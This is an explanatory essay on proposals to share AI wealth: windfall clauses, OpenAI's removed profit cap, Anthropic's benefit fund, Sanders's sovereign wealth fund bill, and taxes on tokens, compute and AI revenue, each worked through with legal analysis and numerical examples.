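A company that promises to share a windfall could win goodwill from customers and attract staff who care how their employer behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with strong reputations for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with poor ones. They also expect governments to be slower to tax or seize such a company. In a loose precedent from 1946, the mining company Union Minière offered the colonial government of the Congo a large check for social welfare. It had made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared criticism and nationalization. The governor turned the check down because he did not want to draw attention to the profits.

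The company would get these benefits immediately and pay much later, if ever. In the paper's example, a company has a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onward. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that promise costs about $649 million today, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The paper's legal defense of the clause also relies on this low expected cost. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets directors make reasonable gifts, and its courts should judge a gift by what directors knew when they promised it. A shareholder who objected would have about three years from the signing to sue.

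The cost is this low only because the windfall is remote. By the same method, a company with a 10 percent chance of owing $171 billion a year, starting in ten years, would be promising about $60 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026 (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), so they evidently do not consider very large profits a remote possibility. The promise is therefore probably no longer cheap for the leading companies. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that companies would become less willing to sign as their prospects improved.

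### Would sharing the prize make the race safer?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found another reason to sign a windfall clause. They started from an existing model in which several companies race to build a transformative AI system. Each company has a given level of capability and chooses how much safety to build in. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the system causes no disaster, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing.

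The model also includes "enmity," which measures how much a company minds losing to a rival. At 0, a rival's victory is as good as its own. At 1, it is as bad as a disaster. If the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses:

safety = lead over the nearest rival ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

A company with a narrow lead and a bitter rival therefore cuts safety the most. Under a windfall clause, the winner gives part of the prize to good causes, which the losers value too. Losing hurts less, so companies have less reason to cut corners. The clause multiplies enmity by:

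(1 − share pledged) ÷ (1 − share pledged × dislike of the donations)

A company's dislike of the donations ranges from 0, if it values them as much as keeping the money, to 1, if it thinks they are as bad as a disaster. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, the companies pledge half the prize, and their dislike is 0.2. Enmity then falls to 0.5 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.28.

| | No clause | Half the prize pledged |
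|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40 percent | 72 percent |
| Winner's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Loser's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The payoffs are expressed as fractions of what winning would be worth if there were no risk of disaster. The winner comes out ahead even after giving away half its prize, because the prize is much more likely to exist.

Companies do not always benefit from joining. In the model's typical race between two companies, when neither yet knows who is ahead, pledging the entire prize is worthwhile as long as dislike of the donations is no higher than 0.4. That limit rises when there are more competitors or their capabilities are closer together. A company with a large lead can already be fully safe, so it gains nothing by signing.

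Bova and colleagues make the promise binding only if every competitor signs, so that no signatory is put at a disadvantage. But any one company could then cancel the arrangement by refusing, and there are serious developers in both the United States and China.

The paper calls an early promise credible because companies that later learn where they stand in the race would usually still prefer the clause to no clause. That argument covers companies that might quit partway through the race. Once the race is over, though, the winner has already benefited from the extra safety and has the profits. The model assumes that the winner pays. The paper acknowledges that a real winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and replies that companies have a strong incentive to find credible ways of committing themselves. They do have that incentive, but it does not by itself make their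 commitments credible.

### Ways out of the contract

American law offers several protections to a company that wants to pay. Courts generally enforce promises to charities. The distributor could also take on duties in return, such as publicizing the company's gifts, which would make the clause an ordinary contract. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a Delaware court would be very unlikely to block the payments at a shareholder's request, since that would harm an innocent recipient.

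One option for a company that does not want to pay is to refuse once the profits arrive. A court could easily calculate the debt, but it would normally award no more than the company owed plus interest. Suppose the company owes $171 billion, thinks it has a 60 percent chance of losing and expects to spend $1 billion on lawyers. Refusing would cost it about $104 billion on average, so it would do better to refuse unless it values its reputation at more than $67 billion.

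The company could also break the contract before the profits arrive, for example by selling its most promising technology to a company that never signed. The recipients may then have no adequate remedy. English courts, whose rules on this resemble those of other common-law countries, usually value a loss as of the date of the breach and ignore losses they consider speculative. The distributor would have to persuade a judge that one business unit was about to earn more than 1 percent of world output while the unit's owner denied it. A court can sometimes order a company to keep its promise instead of paying damages, but it generally will not if money would be adequate compensation, if the recipient gave nothing in return, or if the order would hurt a buyer who acted in good faith.

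Better drafting would help somewhat. The contract could leave the valuation to a panel of experts, although the company would want AI skeptics on it. The company could promise a special class of shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order the delivery of something the recipient cannot buy elsewhere. Better still, it could hand over the shares at the start, so the recipients would not have to sue for them.

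O'Keefe and colleagues partly address sales of technology. The sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the company. But this works only if the price reflects the coming windfall. Controlling shareholders who knew more than the market could sell the technology cheaply in exchange for shares in the buyer, and collect the windfall through those shares.

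Companies could also redefine or hide their profits. Moving profits to a subsidiary is fairly easy to prevent, because the contract can cover the whole corporate group. Reinvestment is harder to deal with. A company can report low profits for years while it spends heavily on research and data centers, and nobody wants a contract that punishes all investment. One proposal is to base the payments on the company's stock market value, which managers cannot push down without angering shareholders, but the company might then owe a large sum in a year when it made no profit.

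A company this rich could also outspend whoever sued it, or bribe or threaten officials. The paper acknowledges these risks. Its proposed safeguards include requiring the company to pay the distributor's legal fees and to give the distributor access to any AI that might help the company in court. Paying the legal fees is sensible, but access to the AI is another promise that somebody would have to enforce against the same company.

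The question of enforcement may never arise, because investors may avoid companies that have signed such a promise. A rival that has not promised away part of its largest possible profits offers a higher return. One proposed solution is to pay the recipients in shares and let the company sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. This would keep investment coming in, but each new round could put more investors ahead of the recipients.

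### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's cap on investor returns was the closest any major AI company has come to adopting a windfall clause, and it ended in large part because of investors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money for computing power. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected lower multiples for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

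In theory, this promise was much stronger than a windfall clause. Nobody had to define profits relative to the world economy, and the recipient should never have needed to sue because it controlled the company.

The promise still weakened. Press reports in 2023 said the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times an investment would pass 600 times within ten years. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares but lose control. Former employees and charities objected, as did Elon Musk, a co-founder already suing the company. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, but the cap would still be removed.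 The investment firm SoftBank had made part of its funding depend on a restructuring by the end of that year.

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025.

| | From 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times for the first round | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | About 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
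| Control | Nonprofit board governs the for-profit arm | Nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors |

The warrant entitles the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. OpenAI described the extra stake as significant without giving its size. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the company, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The foundation said it would commit $25 billion to health research and protecting people from the risks of AI.

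The attorneys general had a say because they oversee charities and the use of charitable assets. Neither went to court to stop the change. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Between them, they required that:

- the nonprofit keep its power to appoint and remove the company's directors
- directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security
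- a safety committee of the nonprofit be able to halt the release of a model
- the nonprofit's board include at least two people who do not sit on the company's board
- OpenAI give advance notice of major changes in governance

These conditions concern control and safety. None of them put a limit back on what investors can earn.

OpenAI's defenders can argue that it didn't break its promise, because the nonprofit was entitled to the excess and its board agreed to the exchange. The old claim was worth nothing unless OpenAI first paid every investor up to the cap, while the new shares had value immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the cap made sense when one company might dominate advanced AI, but not when there are many strong competitors.

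Critics reply that OpenAI used the cap to assure the public and recruits that extreme gains would go to humanity, then removed it when such gains began to look possible. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the two sides were not fully independent when they negotiated.

The numbers help to settle part of this. OpenAI has not published the total that investors and employees could have received under their caps. Suppose it was $1 trillion. Ignoring the warrant, the nonprofit would receive:

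| Total paid to all owners over time | Under the cap | With 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the cap once payments pass about $1.35 trillion. It gained from the change in every smaller outcome and lost heavily in the largest ones, although the warrant would make up some of that loss. The cap was meant for the largest outcomes, so the critics are right about the promise to the public, even if OpenAI broke no contract.

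Lawyers who study the windfall clause have worried mostly about a rich company defying a court. But OpenAI negotiated its cap away before it had made an annual profit, with the agreement of the organization that stood to benefit. A company bound by a windfall clause could likewise offer the distributor a definite sum now in exchange for a claim that may never pay out, and a responsible trustee might well accept.

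### What companies have pledged since

No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause like the one proposed in 2020. The name Windfall Trust now belongs to a nonprofit that studies how to share wealth from AI. The closest recent commitment is Anthropic's pledge, announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), to put 5 percent of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline.

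Canelakes put the fund's stake at about $74 billion on November 23. The baseline is reportedly Anthropic's initial public offering price of $83 a share, so the next increase would come at about $124.50. Anthropic would then be worth about $2.25 trillion, and the additional 2 percent about $45 billion.

Like a windfall clause, this arrangement can give away a larger share as the company grows. It also avoids disputes over the definition of profit, because the fund already holds its shares. But the board can decline to add more, and the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so no independent distributor can take Anthropic to court. Anthropic says it chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving, which might include direct payments to "specific populations." That flexibility comes with less outside supervision. Attorneys general could bargain over OpenAI's restructuring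 because a charity owned the claim, but they would normally have much less authority over a fund like Anthropic's.

Anthropic has not said when the fund will start paying out. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said it was hard to discuss because it was "all so abstract" (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

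Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. Canelakes reports that the company's stock market filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Founders can bind themselves through the Founders Pledge, which commits technology entrepreneurs to give a percentage of the proceeds when they sell their shares. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with the Giving Pledge, a nonbinding promise by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth.

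## How would a public fund that owns AI shares work?

A public wealth fund already owns its shares, so it does not depend on a company keeping a promise to share profits. But most citizens need cash for expenses like rent, so someone has to turn the shares into cash and decide who gets it.

Sanders's bill would take half of every large AI company. OpenAI has suggested a fund that would invest widely, with AI companies helping to seed it. Trump has talked about government stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI might donate its share, but only Sanders has put his terms into a bill.

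### Half of every large AI company

The bill's design comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed that generative AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own shares. They argue that the public deserves a stake partly because companies built their models on millions of copyrighted works without permission. Unlike a windfall clause, a tax paid in shares does not require measuring profit.

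The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. That covers Nvidia's chips and Amazon's data centers as well as the AI labs. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI operations, which is very little time for a company the size of Amazon, and the fund would get half of only those operations.

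Companies would have to pay with new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the center-right American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury. If the company were worth $100 billion, each old share would fall in value from $1 billion to $500 million. The company would lose no cash, so the cost would fall on its existing shareholders, including founders and venture capitalists, but also pension funds and ordinary savers who own Nvidia or Microsoft through index funds.

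Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill would charge it again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for employees. For every new share, the fund would get another one free. Suppose the fund already owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells investors $10 billion of new shares to build a data center worth exactly that. The company is now worth $110 billion, divided like this:

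| Owner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The fund | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| Original private shareholders | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| New investors | | $10 billion |

The original shareholders would break even only if the data center were worth $20 billion, twice what it cost. If the company borrowed the $10 billion instead, the shareholders would lose nothing. The bill would therefore push AI companies to borrow instead of selling shares, which the labs have relied on heavily to raise money.

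The $200 million threshold also creates a notch like the ones Senator Williams found in Nixon's plan. A start-up with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but at $201 million its owners would owe half of the company. If investors valued it at $4 billion, the last $2 million of sales would cost its owners $2 billion. The bill would require large customers to report what they buy, to catch companies that understate their sales. A summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the reporting threshold at $25 million.

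A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would vote the fund's shares and elect as many of each company's directors as those votes allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

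With half the votes, the fund could block any proposal. It could usually pass one too, because some private shareholders never vote. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had asked only for limited governance powers. Sanders told reporters that the board members could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

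### Where would $1,000 a person come from?

Sanders's Senate office says the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent a year:

$7 trillion × 5 percent = $350 billion a year

$350 billion ÷ 342 million people = about $1,020 each

A family of four would get about $4,100. That is less than a third of what Nixon's $1,600 would be worth today, but the fund would pay every family.

The press release does not list the companies behind the $7 trillion. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and that OpenAI was worth $852 billion. Half of their combined value is about $0.9 trillion, so most of the remaining $6.1 trillion would have to come from large companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies make a great deal of money, which weakens the objection that AI companies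 make none.

But Sanders said the payments would come from dividends, and profitable technology companies tend to pay small ones. He acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. A company has to pay the same dividend on every share of a given class, so to send the fund $350 billion, the companies would also have to pay their private shareholders $350 billion. The $700 billion total is roughly what all the companies in the S&P 500 now pay in dividends each year, which is a little over 1 percent of their market value.

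The table shows what each person would receive at different dividend rates if the fund paid out all its dividends, and what would happen if share prices and dividends both fell by a quarter.

| Dividend as a share of company value | Cash to the fund | Per person | Per person after a 25 percent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $350 billion | $1,020 | $770 |
| 2 percent | $140 billion | $410 | $310 |
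| 1 percent | $70 billion | $200 | $150 |

Companies could also return cash by buying back their own shares, as many American companies prefer to do. A buyback would raise the fund's percentage stake in the company but bring it no cash unless the fund sold shares.

The text says that no payment may require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call reports this as a ban on sales, but the text does not plainly stop the commission from choosing to sell some. Most large investment funds raise part of their cash by selling shares. If a fund sold 5 percent of its shares every year, a 50 percent stake would shrink to about 30 percent in ten years, but the remaining shares would be worth more than the original stake as long as share prices rose by more than about 5 percent a year. Discouraging sales therefore preserves the fund's votes but reduces the payments it can make.

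The commission could instead use its votes to demand higher dividends. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, says that forcing a dividend would be hard to reconcile with working through ordinary corporate governance. He also considers collecting more shares each year, which could eventually leave private owners with almost nothing. Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, sees public ownership as valuable mainly for the control it gives over the companies, and he doubts that it would raise much revenue.

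Sanders's commissioners would face the same choice between control and revenue. The bill does not include paying citizens among their goals. If they stopped a company from automating jobs, they would probably lower the value of the shares that the payments depend on.

The fund would not guarantee anyone a check, even if it had plenty of cash. Under the bill, 5 percent of the fund's value is "authorized to be appropriated," which means Congress would have to pass another law to spend it. Congress could use the money for direct payments, health care, education or housing. If half went to services, the checks would be about $510. Congress fought for three years over the amounts in Nixon's bill, and Sanders has postponed that fight until after the fund exists.

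### If share prices fell by a quarter

A 25 percent fall in share prices would cut the fund from $7 trillion to $5.25 trillion. Five percent of that is $262.5 billion, $87.5 billion less than before. The bill bases each year's limit on the average of the fund's month-end values, so if prices fell halfway through the year, the limit would be about $895 a person that year and $770 the next. Averaging over five years would make the cut much more gradual.

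Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. That is true in the sense that the Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares. But people who had come to count on $1,020 would get $250 less, and if Congress had been using the money for health care or schools, it would have to cut services, raise taxes or borrow.

A fund that owned only AI shares would work much better in some futures than in others. If AI took over a great deal of work and its makers kept the profits, payments would rise as wages fell. If AI disappointed, payments would fall, but fewer people would need them. The fund would work badly if AI replaced workers while competition among AI companies drove their prices down. The gains would then go to customers, and the fund would have little to pay people who had lost their jobs.

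### OpenAI's fund

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a set of policy recommendations published on April 6, 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) describes. The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in growth driven by AI. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to seed it. The fund could hold a diversified mix of long-term assets and pay the returns to citizens.

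OpenAI did not specify how large the fund would be, what companies would contribute, who would run it or when it would start. Its web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

Diversifying would solve some of the problems in Sanders's bill. The fund could sell assets to make payments without giving up control of any company, and it would not depend on AI companies' dividends. If AI companies made up a fifth of its holdings, a 25 percent fall in their shares would reduce its value by only 5 percent. But citizens would get much less of the gain if AI companies captured a large part of the economy, the outcome the proposal is meant to address. The public would also have almost no vote in how those companies behaved.

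### Trump's stakes

On June 5, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund while Anthropic stayed out. Two weeks later, Fortune noted that the White House had not said how much it wanted to own or what it would do with the shares.

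In July, SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 5 percent of the stake's value each year, it would distribute $2.1 billion, or about $6 for each American. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 percent, the combined stake would be worth about $700 billion and the annual payout would be about $100 a person.

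OpenAI wanted other labs to join, but according to Tom's Hardware, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred shares to cash payments. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that one possibility was to put the shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A family might then own AI shares for years before it could spend any of the money.

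If OpenAI made the donation by issuing new shares to the government, everyone else's stake would shrink in proportion. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 percent, would bear about $11 billion of the $42.6 billion and have that much less to give away.

| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's fund | Trump's stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Current shareholders of AI companies with more than $200 million in AI sales | Partly AI companies, in amounts not yet set | OpenAI's current shareholders, if it donates |
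| Who controls the shares | A seven-member commission with half the votes | Not stated | Not stated |
| What citizens receive | Up to 5 percent of the fund's value a year, in checks or services | A share of the fund's returns | Possibly shares in personal accounts |
| When | After Congress passes a spending law, once the fund holds the shares | No date | No date |

None of the three seems to have advanced much since August. According to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), Sanders's bill went on June 18 to the Senate Finance Committee, which rejected Nixon's plan in 1970. By mid-August the bill had no cosponsors and had not moved further. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

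Late that month, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, wrote that public co-ownership of AI commanded a bipartisan consensus. That overstated the agreement, since Sanders and Trump had agreed on little beyond the principle. On October 7, Cameron still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation. OpenAI does not appear to have handed over any shares, and Anthropic has since set up a fund that it owns itself.

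### Is it a tax or a seizure?

The Constitution allows Congress to tax, but it requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argues that Sanders's plan is "very obviously on the taking side of the line," partly because Sanders has said he wants control of the companies. The post argues that if calling a seizure a tax were enough to avoid paying compensation, the government could take a house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights.

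Defenders reply that governments have long collected taxes in kind. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court case that upheld a Maryland tax requiring oyster packers to give the state a tenth of their empty shells. The case is good evidence that a tax need not be paid in money, but it is a weaker answer to the blog's objection, because the shells gave Maryland no say in how packers ran their businesses.

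The bill also calls the tax an excise on AI "activity," presumably because the Constitution makes a direct tax on property much harder to levy. But the tax hardly depends on activity, since a company with more than $200 million in sales owes half its shares however much AI business it does.

Sanders could strengthen the legal case by taking nonvoting shares or letting companies pay the same value in cash. Either change would give up the public control that he says sets his plan apart from Altman's. A donation avoids the legal problem if it is voluntary, but companies can come under pressure to give. Axios reported that when OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models.

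### A government that regulates what it owns

OpenAI's timing illustrates the most common objection to public stakes. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. He argues that it cannot stay neutral while it owns part of the companies (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). An official who ordered a company to delay a dangerous model would lower the value of the government's own shares.

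Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a stake created by Congress would be more open and accountable than the deals Trump has struck with companies such as Intel, in which the government holds 9.9 percent. Under Sanders's bill, commissioners could not own AI shares, could not have worked for an AI company in the previous two years and could not join one for five years after leaving. They would have to publish their votes every quarter. The president could fire them only for cause, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials in this way.

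These rules deal with commissioners who might enrich themselves, but they do much less about a Congress that has come to depend on $350 billion a year from the companies it regulates. Avi-Yonah notes the economist Dean Baker's argument that the government is already a kind of partner, because it collects 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. That is a fair point, but Sanders's bill would make the government's interest much larger. The government now takes $21 of each $100 of profit. If it also owned half the shares, it would have a claim on half of the remaining $79, for a total of $60.50.

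Avi-Yonah sees a risk that voters would blame the government, as part owner, if an AI system caused serious harm. That might make officials more careful about safety, or reluctant to admit that anything had gone wrong.

The American Action Forum also worries about competition. Federal law bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, but the commission would place directors with identical goals on every company's board. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, and the think tank asks how anyone could enforce that. This is a serious concern for prices, but common ownership might improve safety. In the model by Bova and colleagues, companies cut corners because they don't want to lose the race, and an owner with half of every company would care much less about which one won. The bill may give up some of that benefit by banning coordination.

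### Would the government be borrowing to invest?

Wealth funds in Norway and Alaska began with income from oil that their governments owned or controlled. DeHaven thinks this makes them a poor precedent for a fund built from private companies' shares. The federal government also runs large deficits, so if it bought AI shares it would in effect be borrowing to invest.

If the fund borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5 percent interest and earned 7 percent on its AI shares, it would gain $25 billion a year after interest, or about $73 for each American. A 25 percent fall in share prices would wipe out $250 billion, or ten years of gains.

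Sanders's bill and OpenAI's donation partly avoid this objection because the government would get the shares free. Avi-Yonah lists this among the advantages that Bearer-Friend and Polcz claim for the plan. But a government that owns $7 trillion in shares and owes far more than that in bonds could sell some shares to pay down debt. By keeping them, it takes much the same gamble as an investor who borrows to buy stocks. The objection would apply most clearly to OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund if Congress had to supply any seed money that companies did not.

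### Would the companies leave?

Analysts quoted by The Center Square predicted that Sanders's bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill tries to prevent such moves by treating a company that moves its headquarters overseas as American if its old shareholders own more than half of the new parent. The rule would also apply if the company's managers mostly stayed in the United States, along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. A company could avoid the rule by merging into a group that already did substantial business in its new home country.

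These rules would stop a company from leaving the United States only on paper. They would do little to stop a new company from starting in London or Singapore, or researchers from moving to join it. The tax covers "any corporation or partnership," which on its face includes foreign ones, but the Treasury would struggle to make a Chinese lab issue shares. Investors choosing where to back the next AI company would know that in the United States half of the company would go to the government once its sales passed $200 million.

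Leaving the United States would still be expensive for today's leading AI companies, because their data centers, customers and staff are mostly there. The bigger risk is probably that new companies would start in other countries and the American fund would have no stake in them.

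## How much could taxes on computing power and AI use raise, and when would they start?

A tax on AI could raise money within a year or so of becoming law, and the government would not have to own any part of a company to collect it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei suggested one in May 2025. Each time someone uses a model and its developer makes money, he said, perhaps 3 percent of that revenue could go to the government for redistribution. He called this a token tax, although a tax on revenue does not require counting tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. He conceded that the tax was not in his own economic interest.

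By the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in about $100 billion a year. At Amodei's rate:

$100 billion × 3 percent = $3 billion a year

$3 billion ÷ 342 million people = about $9 each

A family of four would get about $35. To pay everyone $1,000, roughly what Sanders's office expects from his fund, the tax would have to raise $342 billion:

$342 billion ÷ 3 percent = $11.4 trillion

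That is 114 times what the two companies take in, and more than a third of everything the United States produces in a year.

A higher rate would raise more money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10 percent tax on the AI it uses.

| AI revenue in a year | Raised at 3 percent | Per person | Raised at 10 percent | Per person |
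|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $3 billion | $9 | $10 billion | $29 |
| $1 trillion | $30 billion | $88 | $100 billion | $292 |
| $3.42 trillion | $103 billion | $300 | $342 billion | $1,000 |
| $11.4 trillion | $342 billion | $1,000 | $1.14 trillion | $3,333 |

A real tax would also cover Google, Microsoft and others, so its base might be several times larger than $100 billion. But the table's estimates depend on customers buying just as much at the higher price and on other countries letting Washington tax sales to their residents.

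Axios added that a token tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as fast as Amodei expects. To raise $1 trillion over ten years at 3 percent, AI companies would need average sales of $3.3 trillion a year, which is possible but would make them a very large part of the economy. A tax at that rate could not fund a full basic income. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually. Covering that with a 3 percent tax would take about $170 trillion a year in AI revenue, which is more than the world's annual output.

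### What could Congress tax?

| Tax on | Who would probably pay in the end | How companies could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data center owners and their customers, or chip makers if they had to cut prices | Build data centers abroad, or do more with fewer chips |
| Computing time | AI developers and their customers | Train and run models abroad, or more efficiently |
| Electricity | Data center owners and their customers | Generate power on site |
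| Tokens | Businesses and people who use AI | Change what counts as a token |
| AI revenue | Businesses and people who use AI, and shareholders where profit margins are wide | Bundle AI with other products, or sell it cheaply to an affiliate |
| Excess profits | Shareholders | Report lower profits, or move them to another country |

The easiest way to escape taxes on chips, computing time and electricity is to move the machines. An American company can rent a data center in Canada and serve customers in Ohio from there. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a plan by Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, to end tax breaks for data centers and tax their gross receipts. Analysts at the Tax Foundation warned that a change aimed only at American data centers could push investment overseas. A tax on sales to customers in Ohio would apply wherever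 the computers were.

The sums are also small. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on large data centers that she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, or about $5 a person. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, note that utilities do not monitor power that a data center generates for itself. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, say that a tax on the computing used to train models discourages the training that improves them, and raises less as developers learn to train with less computing.

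AI companies already count tokens, which makes them look easier to tax, but each company defines its own. Wamhoff and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different counts in different models. If Congress charged $1 per million tokens, a company could halve its tax by making each token cover twice as much text. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, raised a similar problem with robots, asking "What counts as one robot?" (Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026)). Taxing the value of tokens instead of their number removes most of the incentive to do this, because a token that covered twice as much text would sell for about twice as much.

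Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, combined two of these taxes in a House bill introduced on August 6, 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a developer would pay 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever was higher. TaxProf Blog reports that Casar told an interviewer he combined them to stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token.

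A company that sells AI at market prices would usually owe more based on its revenue, while the token measure would matter more for a company that gives AI away. Suppose a search company's models process tokens worth $20 billion a year, but it earns only $5 billion from selling AI. It would owe $150 million based on revenue or $400 million based on tokens, and would pay the larger amount. Someone would have to estimate the market price of the tokens the company didn't sell.

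A tax on excess profits would be the fairest of the six in principle, and Gordon and Patel agree that taxing a true windfall leaves investment intact. But a windfall is hard to distinguish from the reward for taking a risk. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion on AI. Nine fail and the tenth takes in $120 billion, a profit of $110 billion. As a group, the investors have made $20 billion. A 50 percent tax on the winner would take $55 billion, leaving the group $35 billion worse off than if nobody had invested. If the government also refunded half of the losers' $90 billion, it would collect a net $10 billion, half of the group's true gain. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) write in *Public finance in the age of AI* that treating gains and losses symmetrically is difficult in practice. Congress also seems unlikely to pay $45 billion to the owners of failed AI companies.

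### Should the government tax AI when businesses use it?

Economists generally object to taxing what businesses use to make other things. Korinek and Lockwood apply a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that under certain conditions a government does better to tax what people finally consume. Suppose an accounting firm can produce a report for $100 with AI, or for $102 with older software and more staff time. A 3 percent tax on the AI method raises its cost to $103, so the firm switches to the older method. The country spends $2 more on the same report, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished report would raise money without changing how the firm made it.

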